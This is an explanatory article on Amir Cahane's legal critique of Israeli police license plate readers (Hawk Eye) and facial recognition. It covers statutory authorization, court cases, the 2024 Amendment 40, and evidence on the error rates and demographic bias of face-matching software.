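# Amir Cahane on facial recognition and police cameras in Israel

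## Who Amir Cahane is and what the police cameras do

Amir Cahane is an Israeli researcher of surveillance law who has criticized how the Israel Police acquires and uses automated cameras. Since 2015, the police have run a network of road cameras called Hawk Eye (Ein HaNetz in Hebrew) that reads the license plates of passing cars. Other cameras can supply images to facial recognition software, which identifies people by their faces. A law permitting the plate readers took effect only in January 2024. The law does not cover facial recognition, which ministers and members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, have been trying to authorize since 2021.

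Cahane argues that the police need clear permission in law before they use a tool that infringes people's rights, and that they have tended not to wait for it. He and Tehilla Shwartz-Altshuler of the Israel Democracy Institute have also argued that facial recognition makes biased errors and deters people from acting freely in public, and that the government's draft law offered too little oversight.

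### Cahane's work

Cahane is a doctoral student at the Hebrew University's law faculty and a former researcher in the Israel Democracy Institute's program on democracy in the information age. The Hebrew University's profile page, *Amir Cahane*, lists law degrees from Reichman University and Cambridge and a bachelor's degree in statistics and management from Tel Aviv University. He is a research fellow on Three Generations of Digital Human Rights, a project with European Research Council funding.

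Most of Cahane's writing is about intelligence agencies and communications data rather than cameras. It includes his 308-page Hebrew book of 2019, *Regulation of Online Surveillance in Israeli Law and Comparative Law*, and its 2020 successor on the oversight of online surveillance. (The university credits both books to Cahane "with Yuval Shany"; the institute's page for the 2019 book names Cahane as author and Shany as supervisor.) During the pandemic he studied how the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, tracked the location of coronavirus carriers, which is the test case in Cahane (2021), *Israel's SIGINT Oversight Ecosystem*. Cahane (2024), *Expanding Surveillance Powers?*, analyses a draft law to widen that agency's powers. The Hebrew University describes his doctoral project as a study of social scoring, intelligence from open sources and measures against encryption.

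Cahane came to write about the police mainly through the issue of spyware. The Israel Democracy Institute's author page, *Adv. Amir Cahane*, lists several pieces, some written with Shwartz-Altshuler, on reports that Israeli police had used the NSO Group's phone-hacking software, allegedly without warrants or explicit statutory authorization. He makes a similar objection to Hawk Eye.

His views on police cameras appear in a handful of texts, which differ a great deal in how much they say about the subject:

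- 2022, a professional opinion for the Israel Democracy Institute, with Shwartz-Altshuler. The whole text is about police cameras, and mostly about facial recognition. Shwartz-Altshuler and Cahane, in *Biometric and Facial Recognition Bill*, respond to a memorandum, meaning a draft government bill that a ministry publishes for public comment before the bill goes to the Knesset. They call it "abusive and disproportionate". They had already submitted an opinion in July 2021 on the gap between identifying a plate and identifying a face.
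- 2026, an article in the *Israel Law Review*, by Cahane alone. Cahane, in *Future-Proofing Israeli Surveillance Law*, examines how legislators draft a law so that it still applies to technologies and needs they cannot yet foresee. The Shin Bet's statute is the test case, and the abstract mentions neither police nor cameras.
- 18 July 2026, a blog post, by Cahane alone. Cahane (2026), in *Future Proofing Surveillance Law in Israel*, again writes mainly about the Shin Bet. Plate readers come up twice in passing: once as an example of officials relying on their general powers, and once among episodes "liable to recur". Facial recognition does not come up.
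- Undated, a talk at a workshop that the University of Gothenburg hosted with CRISP, a surveillance research centre. Sweetland, in *Israeli police criticised for lack of oversight on acquisition and deployment*, reports Cahane's warning about "a disturbing pattern of acquire first and ask questions later". The subject was the police's AI surveillance tools in general.

The case against facial recognition rests almost entirely on a text with two authors, and the published summary does not show who contributed which argument. Cahane's solo writing applies to the cameras through a more general point about legal authority. Neither the opinion nor the blog post covers the 2023 government bill, the terms of the 2024 law or the private bills of 2025, so applying his arguments to them means inferring from his earlier writing.

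### How a license plate reader works

License plate recognition is the simpler technology. Amit Cohen lays out the process in a Hebrew paper for the Institute for National Security Studies, Cohen (2026), *Technological Surveillance in Democracies*, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. A camera photographs a passing vehicle.
2. Software finds the plate in the image and reads its number.
3. The system adds the time and the camera's location. More advanced readers also note the type and colour of the car.
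4. The resulting record goes into a database.
5. An officer searches the database later, or the system checks each new number against a watchlist and sends an alert when it finds one that the police are looking for.

Hawk Eye does both of the things in the last step. The draft rules for it, the Ministry of National Security's *Police Ordinance Regulations (Special Photography System Identifying License Plates)* (2024), let authorized officers search the stored records or receive live alerts. ("Special photography system" is the legal term for cameras that identify objects or people automatically.) Under the draft, the police would keep records from fixed cameras for two years and from mobile cameras for one. The draft also required the system to read at least 95 percent of plates correctly, by day and night and in changing weather. A misread plate will usually produce a number that nobody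 is looking for, but occasionally it will cause a false match, an alert that wrongly reports a vehicle or person as being on the watchlist.

A number plate identifies a car, and how much it reveals about a person is open to some argument. In *The Use of Identification and Monitoring Technologies in Public Space* (2020), a paper for the Knesset's research centre, Roy Goldschmidt notes that people regard plate data as less intimate than face data, partly because several people often drive the same car. But he adds that simply accumulating records creates a location database covering a great many road users. Cohen makes the point more sharply, arguing that the police can easily link a plate to its registered owner, and that a long enough series of sightings can show where that person works, which clinics they visit and which political or religious events they attend. One camera on one road reveals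 very little, but the data becomes sensitive when there are many cameras and the records are stored for a long time. Most of those records will concern drivers whom nobody suspected of anything.

Accounts differ on what Hawk Eye does with the people inside a car. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI), which has petitioned against the system, writes in *The Tools* that it photographs the occupants as well as the plate. law.co.il's *Israeli Ministerial Committee for Legislation Authorizes Police use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2022) describes a network that can identify drivers and passengers. Identifying someone from a photograph also requires a person or software to recognise the face.

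### How facial recognition works

Facial recognition also begins with an image, but the software cannot simply read off an identifier. It has to construct one:

1. The software detects that the image contains a face.
2. It turns the face into a template, a set of numbers that describes the features. Goldschmidt gives the distance between the eyes as an example; current systems mostly use a neural network that has learned for itself which features tell people apart.
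3. It compares the template with one or more stored templates and gives each comparison a similarity score.
4. It checks the score against a threshold that the operator has chosen.
5. If the score passes the threshold, the system reports a match or sends an alert.

The comparison can be one-to-one, as when a phone checks that the person holding it is its owner. Police cameras in a street make one-to-many comparisons, comparing each passing face with every template on the watchlist. Each extra comparison raises the chance of mistaking a stranger for someone on the list.

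Facial recognition differs most from plate reading in its reliance on a threshold. Plate numbers either match or don't, but two images of a face are only more or less alike, even when they show the same person, because light, angle and age change how a face looks. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the police set the threshold at 0.8. A wanted man in poor light who scores 0.75 triggers no alert, while a stranger who resembles him and scores 0.82 does. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would catch the wanted man but also flag more strangers. No threshold eliminates both missed matches and false alerts, so someone has to decide how many of each to accept.

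Shwartz-Altshuler and Cahane see a "vast qualitative gap" between identifying an inanimate object, such as a license plate, and identifying a human face, and they treat it as the fundamental problem with police use of facial recognition. The distinction holds at least in that a driver can avoid plate recognition by leaving the car at home and has no similar way to avoid facial recognition.

It is hard to establish whether the police already use facial recognition inside Israel. When Goldschmidt asked public bodies in 2020, none said that its own staff used it. The police sent a very general answer and asked him not to publish it. But the Privacy Protection Authority, the state's privacy regulator, told him that the police and the defence establishment used both face and plate recognition in various ways. The position is clearer in the occupied territories, where ACRI, drawing on a *Washington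 Post* investigation and an Amnesty International report, describes extensive use by the military and police in the West Bank and East Jerusalem.

### Live identification and later search

Both technologies can be used for live identification or for later searches. The explanatory notes to a private member's bill, the Knesset's *Bill to Amend the Police Ordinance (Biometric Photography System)* (2025), describe how each works for faces. In live identification, the police enter a person's details in advance and the system alerts them when a camera films that person. In a later search, the police go through footage already recorded.

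Live identification requires a watchlist of people the police have already decided to look for. In principle, the system could within seconds discard every face that doesn't match. A later search doesn't require a list made in advance, but it does require keeping footage of everyone who passed. If a camera films a square during a demonstration on Monday, a live system with ten names on its list could alert the police to those ten people. If the recording is still on file on Thursday, an officer could take any participant's face from it and search for that face in footage from other places, even if nobody was interested in that person on Monday.

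It also follows that a camera without facial recognition can supply material for it later. *Revealed*, an investigation by the Israeli journalism outlet Shomrim, counted 6,600 police cameras in public spaces. It quotes a critic, Gan-Mor, who believes the police are already buying hardware on the assumption that they will one day get the authority to recognise faces. That would fit the pattern Cahane complained of at the workshop.

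### The rule on explicit authorization

Israel has a series of Basic Laws that the courts treat as constitutional, rather than a single written constitution. The relevant one here is Basic Law: Human Dignity and Liberty, which the Knesset passed in 1992. Section 7 protects privacy. Section 8 allows the state to infringe that right only through a law, or under express authorization in a law. The law must also fit the values of the State of Israel, serve a proper purpose and infringe the right no more than necessary.

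Cahane thinks the general duties of the police do not authorize them to use the cameras. The Police Ordinance charges the police with preventing and detecting offences, and one could argue that this broad task implies the power to use whatever tools help, even without specific permission. Cahane writes that authorities often assume a general power covers a new technology, and gives Hawk Eye as an example. He concludes that this approach "rests, under Israeli law, on a broken reed", because the constitution requires explicit statutory authorization before the state infringes rights. He does not name the Basic Law, but its Section 8 lays down this requirement.

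Supporters of the cameras accept much of this. The notes to the 2025 Knesset bill cite the general duties of the police as a reason for using biometric cameras, but say that the power to install them needs to be set out in law. Israel's Privacy Protection Law shields police officers from liability for reasonable infringements of privacy in the course of duty, but the notes say that this protection does not in itself give them authority.

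The rule applies well beyond serious crime. *Israeli Court Rules Against Use of 'Smart Cameras' to Enforce Parking Violations* (Edri-Hulata, 2026) reports on a December 2025 court case that revealed local authorities had never received authorization for the plate readers they use to issue fines. The attorney general agreed that the municipalities had installed them without legal authority. By then the cameras had brought in hundreds of millions of shekels.

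Besides a statute, Section 8 requires a proper purpose and a proportionate infringement. A law that gives the police permission can still fail on either of those grounds, which is why ACRI could then challenge the 2024 law itself.

### Timeline of the camera legislation

- 8 July 2021: The government posts a memorandum on special photography systems, covering both plate readers and facial recognition.
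- Spring 2022: A ministerial committee approves the 2022 memorandum, in April according to Kabir (2023), in *The Cameras Law Eliminates the Right to Privacy*; the bill stops when the Knesset dissolves.
- September 2023: The committee approves a government bill on biometric cameras from the ministers Yariv Levin and Itamar Ben Gvir, as Ravia and Hammer (2023), in *Israeli Legislation Committee Endorses a Bill for Facial Recognition Cameras*, report.
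- 8 January 2024: Amendment 40 to the Police Ordinance takes effect; it covers cameras that identify objects such as cars and omits facial recognition.
- 17 March 2025: Knesset member Tzvika Fogel tables private bill P/5646/25, which would add biometric cameras in public spaces.
- 24 March 2025: Fogel and two colleagues table P/5660/25, a Knesset bill for biometric cameras at sports grounds, with a two-year limit.
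- 5 May 2025: Knesset member Keti Shitrit tables P/5773/25, a Knesset bill identical to the sports-grounds proposal.

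## Why Cahane says the police needed a law for Hawk Eye

The police ran Hawk Eye for about ten years before the Knesset passed a law for it, which is the background to Cahane's complaint about general powers. The Knesset acted only after a long court case, and the law is now before the Supreme Court.

### A decade without a law

Work on Hawk Eye began before 2015, the year accounts often give for its start. ACRI and Privacy Israel (2021), in their petition HCJ 641/21, trace it to a tender in 2012 and a pilot in the Sharon region from 2013. The police wanted to catch more stolen cars. Insurance companies and Pointer, a firm that recovers stolen vehicles, helped pay for the system. By 2018 officers in the south were also using it to stop disqualified drivers, and detectives came to rely on its records in robbery, weapons and murder cases.

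Detectives could search Hawk Eye by plate number to see where a car had been, or by place and time to see every car that had passed a camera. One officer tracing stolen cars testified that he downloaded pictures of the vehicles that passed within about ten minutes of each stolen car, then looked for a car or a face that kept turning up. Most of the people in those pictures presumably had nothing to do with the thefts.

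A statute could have specified who was allowed to run such a search and for what purpose. Instead, a Beersheba detective testified in September 2020 that he needed no authorization because the system was open to him as an investigator. ACRI and Privacy Israel note that the police generally need a court order to get a phone's past locations from the phone company, but with Hawk Eye they hold a similar record of a car's movements themselves.

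Singer (2020), in *We Know Where You Drove Last Summer*, an investigation for Shomrim, found the same informality. The police said they used their technology lawfully and under supervision, but some months earlier they had told a non-profit group that they were still drawing up procedures for Hawk Eye. The Privacy Protection Authority had no database registered under that name. One intelligence officer said that colleagues once had to explain on a form why they wanted the data, but that by 2020 almost anyone on the force could retrieve it.

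By then defence lawyers were asking courts to exclude Hawk Eye evidence. In June 2020 Judge Naeel Mohana of the Jerusalem Traffic Court heard the case of a man whom the system had caught driving with a suspended licence. Mohana agreed that Hawk Eye could be an effective tool against crime, but wrote that the police had not shown what legal authority allowed them to use it so extensively. He still refused to throw out the charge.

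### The first petition and Amendment 40

ACRI and Privacy Israel went to the Supreme Court on 28 January 2021. They argued that the police had no explicit statutory authorization, and that a law granting it would still be disproportionate if it let the police record every trip that every driver takes. ACRI's *Police Use Eagle Eye Surveillance System to Track Drivers*, which uses another translation of the system's name, gives the sequence of events:

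- 27 May 2021: At a hearing, the chief justice says that Hawk Eye plainly infringes privacy and that the police cannot operate it under their general powers. The court gives the state 45 days to publish a draft bill. A deputy attorney general had told officials to prepare one as early as 2015.
- 11 January 2022: The court issues a conditional order, which requires the state to justify its conduct. The police have 90 days to explain why they think they can continue without explicit authorization.
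- 2 November 2022: After another hearing, the court gives the state more time to legislate.
- 6 March 2024: The court dismisses the petition by consent, because the Knesset has by then passed Amendment 40 to the Police Ordinance.

The cameras kept running throughout the case. Because it ended by consent, the court never ruled on whether general police powers could authorise Hawk Eye. The chief justice's remark and the conditional order strongly support Cahane's reading of the law, but neither has the force of a ruling.

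Amendment 40 lets the police install and operate the cameras for four purposes, which Ravia and Hammer list:

- preventing, detecting or investigating criminal offences
- preventing serious and imminent harm to people or property
- finding missing people whose safety is in doubt
- enforcing restraining orders and bans on entering public places

The police may keep the data for up to two years and search it without a warrant. ACRI complains that any officer can easily get at the information and that no outside body checks the searches. The draft regulations did restrict access to authorized officers, but the police have authorized more than 7,000, about a quarter of the force, according to IsraelInfo's *Lahav 433 Investigator Used a Secret Tracking System for Personal Ends* (2026). The investigator had looked up a used car that his sister was thinking of buying. He told a disciplinary court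 that the program was always open on his work computer.

### Cahane on general powers and future-proofing

In his *Israel Law Review* article and the related blog post, Cahane treats reliance on general powers as one of several techniques for future-proofing laws. One ordinary reason to want future-proof laws is that legislators are slow. Cahane gives the example of the European Union's AI Act. An expert committee first met in 2018 and a draft followed in 2021, but the drafters had to add rules for generative AI after it took off.

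Surveillance law has the same problem twice over. Legislators know neither which technologies the targets will use nor which ones the agencies will use to follow them. The agencies also have a reason of their own to want flexible laws, because each return to parliament risks a public debate about their methods. Cahane describes these main techniques:

- Neutral wording. The law describes conduct and names no device. Israel's Wiretapping Law is built around the terms "conversation" and "eavesdropping", which officials have applied to hidden microphones, then telephones, then computer communications. An official inquiry, the Merari Report, read the law as covering spyware too.
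- Principles over rules. The law states a general principle, and the executive or a regulator decides what it means in practice.
- General powers. The agency relies on its overall task, as the police did with Hawk Eye. Cahane's other example is an AI profiling system at Ben Gurion Airport.
- Sunset clauses. The law expires on a set date. This looks like the opposite of future-proofing, but Cahane argues that a known end date makes judges and legislators less inclined to interfere before it arrives.
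- Delegation. The law lets a minister change its terms in an emergency, or provides only a skeleton for internal guidelines to fill in. Cahane calls this "second-order future-proofing".

He also mentions regulatory experiments, in which a regulator tests a technology while it is still developing, but doubts that they suit security work.

When the police infer a power to track cars from their duty to prevent crime, the Knesset has not decided anything about tracking cars. The other techniques do involve a decision by the Knesset, but Cahane is concerned about how much of that decision it hands over. The agency is usually the first to decide what a broad word in a law covers, and a minister writes any details the law leaves to regulations. Cahane concludes that the techniques together transfer power from the legislature to the executive or the regulator.

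Cahane's main example is the 2023 memorandum on the Shin Bet. One clause would let a committee of ministers, with the approval of a Knesset subcommittee, give the agency a new power over information whenever its existing powers proved inadequate. The Knesset would agree in advance to powers that nobody had yet described. Another clause would leave the definition of communications data to classified rules, so the public could not see what the agency was allowed to collect.

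Courts can sometimes limit such a power. The *Israel Law Review* article, as Cahane summarizes it, covers the expansion of the Shin Bet's role to coronavirus contact tracing and the later court decision that narrowed the provision that allowed it. But people have to know about a power to challenge it, which is difficult when the rules are secret.

Cahane does not want legislators to give up these techniques. He accepts that national security may be so uncertain that trying to write everything into law would waste the legislature's time, and that this may justify using the techniques cautiously. Israel's unstable politics add to the case, since the Knesset may not be able to return to a subject in four or five years. In exchange, he asks for real oversight of the decisions officials make afterwards.

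The concession applies better to the Shin Bet than to Hawk Eye. By the time the Knesset passed Amendment 40, the police had been reading license plates for ten years, and detectives had described in open court how they used the results. The Knesset could have drawn on that experience to write specific limits.

The police have a partial defense for using Hawk Eye without explicit permission. Nearly nine years passed between the deputy attorney general's instruction and the amendment, and a force that waited would have had no plate readers in that time. But the police probably caused some of the delay by not waiting. They already had the system and were free to use it, so they had little reason to press for a law that might limit them.

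### What the police gain from the cameras

Hawk Eye helps solve crimes. Singer describes the murder of an 18-year-old in the Bedouin town of Hura in June 2019. Police found a burning car on the edge of town with its plate still legible, entered the number into Hawk Eye and reconstructed the suspects' movements over the preceding days. Three people were charged. A former officer described how police used the system to quickly find a stolen car with an infant inside. According to figures that Shomrim obtained, Hawk Eye helped solve 35 percent of the criminal cases that involved a vehicle in one police district.

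That figure shows that detectives found the system useful, but not how many of the cases they would have solved without it. IsraelInfo reports that nationally in 2024, only 6 percent of cases in which the police used images from the system as evidence led to an indictment. This is a crude measure too, since some investigations take years and a record that clears a suspect is also useful.

Cohen argues in his September 2026 paper that plate readers have security value because they can shorten the search for a car linked to an attack or a kidnapping and can connect crime scenes. He compares Hawk Eye with the cameras of Flock Safety, an American company that serves police forces, local authorities and private bodies. Each American authority signs its own contract and decides whether to share its data, but sharing has produced a very large network. Cohen cites an analysis by the Electronic Frontier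 Foundation, a digital rights group, of more than 12 million searches by about 3,900 agencies. More than fifty of them ran hundreds of searches connected with protests and activism in 2025. Some were looking for people suspected of threatening or attacking the protesters, but in many cases the only reason an officer entered was "protest" or the name of the demonstration.

Several American authorities have since cancelled their Flock contracts or let them lapse. An Israeli town cannot opt out of Hawk Eye in the same way, because the police run it nationally. Cohen notes that central control helps officers respond quickly across local boundaries, but also concentrates in one body the power to reconstruct people's movements. The wording of the national law therefore matters more in Israel, where others have fewer chances to refuse the system.

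Cohen also separates the security case for live alerts from the case for keeping everybody's records. An alert about a kidnapper's car does not require two years of data on the drivers around it. The Hura investigation did need stored records, but only for the days before the murder. Some searches go back further. In one car theft case that ACRI and Privacy Israel describe, the police consulted the database five months after the theft and again after ten. These examples support keeping some records for a time, but none required anything close to two years.

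### What Amendment 40 left open

Amendment 40 answered the narrow question of authority. The police no longer have to infer a power to read plates, though the Knesset took biometric identification out of the bill before passing it. (Documents that Shomrim obtained show the police buying cameras equipped with facial recognition anyway.)

Cahane has not analysed the amendment, but it uses several of the techniques he describes. Its wording is fairly neutral, covering cameras that identify an "object", of which a license plate is only one example. It also delegates a good deal. ACRI had objected to the earlier memorandum for leaving significant matters to future regulations, a concern close to Cahane's own. The final law gave the government six months to make the regulations, and the government missed the deadline. The Knesset's National Security Committee approved them only after ACRI filed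 a second petition in August 2024 and asked the court to freeze the system. The police have refused to publish their internal procedures, which rank below the regulations.

The purposes the amendment allows also leave officers a lot of discretion. IsraelInfo reports that the police used Hawk Eye about 516,000 times in 2024 and that 58 percent of those uses fell under research into patterns of offending. Lilach Meir-Wolf of the Public Defender's Office calls that category a dumping ground for uses that don't fit elsewhere. If she is right, the police still decide for themselves what most of the searches are for, despite the statute.

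ACRI thinks the Knesset made the wrong choice on other points. In its comments on the bill in May 2023, ACRI asked for a ban on any lasting database and for the immediate deletion of data on drivers who were not suspects. The law allows the police to keep both kinds of record. In March 2025 ACRI again petitioned for the law's repeal, and on 14 July 2026 the Supreme Court issued a conditional order. According to ACRI, the state must explain, among other things, the long retention periods, the searches without a warrant, the "pattern investigations", the use of the system for minor offences and the lack of criteria for live alerts. The state must answer by 3 January 2027, and seven justices will hear the rest of the case.

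The dispute is therefore now about whether the law is proportionate, rather than whether the police have one. Cahane's point about general powers cannot settle this question, but his account of delegation helps explain why it arose so soon.

### Municipal cameras

Local authorities are a good test of the argument because they bought similar technology under a different general power. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Operation of Surveillance Cameras by Local Authorities in Public Spaces* (2024) examined five of them. All five had installed license plate readers without explicit authorization, relying on their general powers under the Municipalities Ordinance. Rishon LeZion had 76 readers, and the other four had 29 in total. The comptroller told them to stop using the readers.

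The December 2025 case on parking fines was decided on the same point. According to Shomrim's *Ignoring Court Order and Privacy Concerns, Tel Aviv Uses ‘Smart’ Cameras*, Judge Kobi Vardi of the Tel Aviv District Court accepted the attorney general's reasoning that the software not only photographs a car but also stores its number, checks it against other databases and lets people with access work out a driver's patterns of movement. Edri-Hulata (2026) reports in *Rosh HaAyin Cancels Camera Fines* that at least one municipality has since told residents that its camera tickets are void. Tel Aviv continued to issue camera tickets.

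Police use of ordinary municipal cameras is a harder case. The audit found that by June 2023 about 40 local authorities had given the police a direct live feed from their cameras. The ministries, the police and the local authorities' federation had not agreed on any conditions for this. The State Comptroller recommended that they finish an agreement and that the Justice Ministry consider legislation. Of the residents surveyed, 80 percent thought their local authority should install cameras, but they could easily have said so without having police access in mind.

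A judge ruled on the practice in a Tel Aviv drug case in 2026, according to *Court Finds Police Surveillance of Passers-by Illegal* (IsraelInfo, 2026), which summarizes a report in the newspaper *Haaretz*. A police officer watching the municipal feed noticed a man behaving suspiciously. Officers searched him and found packaged heroin and cocaine and a large amount of cash. Magistrate Shamai Becker held that no law allowed the police to monitor the public through municipal cameras, and compared their conduct to Big Brother. He still convicted the man, but said he would take the violation of the man's rights into account in the sentence.

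Becker's finding extends the demand for explicit authorization beyond Cahane's own examples. Hawk Eye and the airport system analyse people or vehicles automatically, but Becker's finding concerned an officer watching a screen. A live feed differs mainly in scale from an officer standing on the corner, who could arguably have seen the same thing without a special statute. A few officers with a feed can watch many streets at once, and the people on those streets cannot tell that anyone is watching.

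As in Mohana's court six years earlier, the judge criticized the police for acting without authority, but the prosecution went ahead. According to Sweetland, Cahane told the Gothenburg workshop that individual court cases play an outsized role because there are so few legal constraints. If the worst result of a case is a lighter sentence for a drug dealer, the police have little reason to wait for a law before they use the next system. Becker's ruling also does not bind other judges, so officers elsewhere can keep watching municipal feeds until a higher court or the Knesset addresses the question.

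## Errors, discrimination and fear of being watched: the case against facial recognition

Shwartz-Altshuler and Cahane start their 2022 opinion with the premise that identifying a face is fundamentally different from identifying a license plate. The Privacy Protection Authority had explained the difference more fully in its August 2021 comments on the first memorandum. Video analysis can reveal people's habits, companions and state of health as well as where they went, and people cannot change their faces if their face data leaks.

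The Authority nonetheless described both technologies as ways of collecting location data, with risks many times greater for faces. It thought this difference of degree was large enough to justify a separate law for facial recognition, so the case for separate treatment doesn't depend on the stronger claim that the two technologies differ in kind.

### The six reasons

Shwartz-Altshuler and Cahane give six reasons why police should not use facial recognition:

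- Errors. The software that matches faces is biased, and more ambitious software that analyses behaviour, predicts violence or profiles people has no proper scientific basis.
- Discrimination and over-enforcement. Software that learns from biased data becomes biased too, and leads to more policing of minorities who are already over-policed.
- Leaks and misuse. Officials may abuse the biometric databases, and the data may leak.
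- Depth of information. The police learn more than who was where and when, potentially including people's moods and sexual orientation.
- Chilling effect. People who fear that smart cameras are watching them stop behaving freely, which includes exercising their political rights.
- Untargeted searches. The system collects data on everyone, so the police end up with the kind of general information that intelligence agencies and the military have.

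The published summary contains no studies or figures for any of the six. The Authority did cite one test of errors, which the American Civil Liberties Union ran in 2018. Amazon's Rekognition software wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress with police photographs of arrested people, and a disproportionate share of the errors involved people of colour. Amazon objected that the testers had set the confidence threshold too low for police work. The software tested is now very old.

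The point about errors contains two claims, which need different evidence. The first is that facial recognition misidentifies people. Two photographs either show the same person or don't, so researchers can count these mistakes and engineers can reduce them. The second concerns software meant to detect anger or a violent disposition in a face. There is no such right answer to train this software on, because an angry expression may not mean that someone is angry, and most angry people don't attack anyone. Better face matching wouldn't solve this problem, so the second claim could remain true even if the first no longer were.

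### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alerts when very few of the people passing the camera are wanted. Suppose 100,000 people walk past and 20 of them are on the watchlist. If the system detects 90 percent of those 20 and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else, it sends 18 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. About 85 percent of the alerts point to the wrong person.

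British police guidance suggests a false alert rate below 0.1 percent in most operations, so the rate in the example is roughly the upper limit. Current software can do much better. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested one system in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). With a watchlist of 18,000 images, it estimated one false alert per 5,700 passers-by, while the software detected 89 percent of the passers-by who were on the watchlist. At those rates, the same crowd would produce about 18 correct alerts and 18 false ones. With a watchlist of 1,800 images, false alerts would fall to about two.

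But the balance also depends on how many wanted people pass the cameras. *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (Carter, 2026) reports that British Transport Police scanned more than half a million faces in a London trial and made no arrests. The only alert was false, even though one mistake in half a million is an excellent error rate. The Russian news site CNews put the trial's cost at over £320,000.

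### Tests by demographic group

The National Physical Laboratory tested three face-matching systems on images of the same 401 volunteers, using about 180,000 police custody photographs as the database to search. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the software returned a match for someone who was not in the database.

| Software and setting | White | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women |
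|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, threshold 0.8 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| Corsight, threshold 50 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 1.71 | 0.59 | 2.67 |
| Corsight, threshold 55 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Idemia, thresholds 3052 to 3981 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row comes from the laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), on the software that British police use to search their national database of custody photographs. A search with a Black woman's photograph was about 250 times as likely to return a false match as one with a white person's. This strongly supports the claim of bias, and police were using the system on a large scale, with about 25,000 searches a month according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

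At a threshold of 0.9, the same software made no false matches but found only 92 percent of the people who were in the database. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, British police forces faced a similar trade-off and successfully argued against a setting that reduced the bias because it gave them fewer potential suspects. In *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data regulator, complained that nobody had told the office about the bias.

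The software was also out of date. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* quotes the manufacturer as saying that later versions have much less bias. The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia, which made no mistakes within a range of thresholds in the laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Most of the photographs in that test were sharp and well framed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, which made the faces much easier to recognise than that of a hooded man on a street camera. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that its latest entry in tests by the American standards institute NIST made over 40 percent fewer errors on visa and border photographs than its 2025 entry.

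The Corsight results matter most for Israel. Corsight is an Israeli company, and *Israel Continues to Advance Controversial Police Surveillance Bill* (Weiss, 2022) mentions a report that the company would supply the Israeli police with body cameras that recognise faces. The laboratory tested Corsight's software on video of London and Cardiff streets, with the volunteers walking among the crowd. It judged the software equitable at a threshold of 55 because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. But the software made only seven false matches at that threshold, involving three people, none of them white, and a test with so few errors could easily miss a real difference.

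At a threshold of 50, the difference was significant. With a watchlist of 18,000 images, the laboratory expected one false alert for about every 375 Black women who passed, compared with one per 1,900 people overall. Lowering the threshold from 55 to 50 raised the detection rate by only about two percentage points but tripled the false matches. Whether the software counts as fair can therefore depend on the threshold the police choose.

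None of these tests reports separate results for Arab faces. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compares East African with Eastern European faces, which is relevant to Israelis of Ethiopian descent, though it tests one-to-one comparisons rather than searches. NIST explains that false match rates can vary between groups even when the photographs are excellent, for instance because the software was trained on too few faces from one group. In a search, the effect grows if both the watchlist and the passers-by include many people from the affected group.

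That last finding connects errors to over-enforcement. If police put mostly members of one minority on a watchlist, the software compares an innocent member of that minority with many similar faces, which creates more chances for a false match. Bias in the choice of suspects can therefore produce more errors even if the software hasn't changed.

### From a false match to an arrest

The usual answer to these objections is that an officer checks each match before acting on it. The Home Office relies on this safeguard, under which a trained operator and then an investigator look at the images and must find other evidence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), summarizing a *Guardian* article, reports that police inspectors said in November 2026 that some investigators thought a match was evidence, when it is only a lead. Others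 uploaded images that were blurred or showed several faces.

Training also cannot make human checks fully reliable. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, points out that the software is often better than people at comparing faces and makes its mistakes on the difficult cases, where people may be unable to correct it. By March 2026, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests after false matches, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault after software matched him to a grainy picture of a man in a hood, although the police had no good corroborating evidence.

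The nine cases are few compared with the 2,878 arrests that New York's police attributed to facial recognition in the first five years of its use. But the count includes only cases that came to light, and excludes people whom officers stopped, questioned and let go.

Where the police put the cameras matters as well. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to look for shoplifters mainly in non-white neighbourhoods. Its staff confronted innocent customers there, including an 11-year-old girl, whom they searched. The Israeli police control Mabat 2000, a camera network in occupied East Jerusalem that Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* describes as capable of facial recognition. Palestinians there would face more scrutiny than people in a neighbourhood without such cameras, even if the software never made an error.

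### The objections that don't depend on errors

If facial recognition matched faces perfectly, the first half of the opinion's first reason and part of its second would no longer apply, but most of the other objections would be stronger.

The chilling effect is the clearest example of a harm that greater accuracy would not prevent. The Authority warned that people might stay away from demonstrations, places of worship, clinics and even railway stations. It added that the cameras need not cover the whole country to have this effect, because people who know that there are cameras but not where they are can never be sure that they are not being watched. Someone who fears that the police will record her at a protest has more reason to stay at home if the system is accurate.

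It is hard to say how many people would stay at home, because they leave no record and neither the opinion nor the Authority's comments offer an estimate. After death threats against an organizer of Jerusalem's 2022 Pride march, for example, the police asked to use live facial recognition there, according to Biometric Update's *Jerusalem Police blocked from facial recognition use at Pride March*, which cites *Haaretz*. The request failed because it was too broad. The police wanted to protect the marchers, but the cameras could easily have kept some of them away, since some may not have told their families that they were going.

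The opinion's point about depth of information partly conflicts with its point on errors, which implies that software cannot reliably read moods. If so, the software gives the police guesses about people's minds rather than deep knowledge, though guesses can still do harm if an officer believes them. The Authority had a better argument, which Cohen later made about license plates: a long record of where someone goes is revealing in itself, and can show even their sexual orientation. That argument depends only on accurate matching, not on the doubtful science of reading moods.

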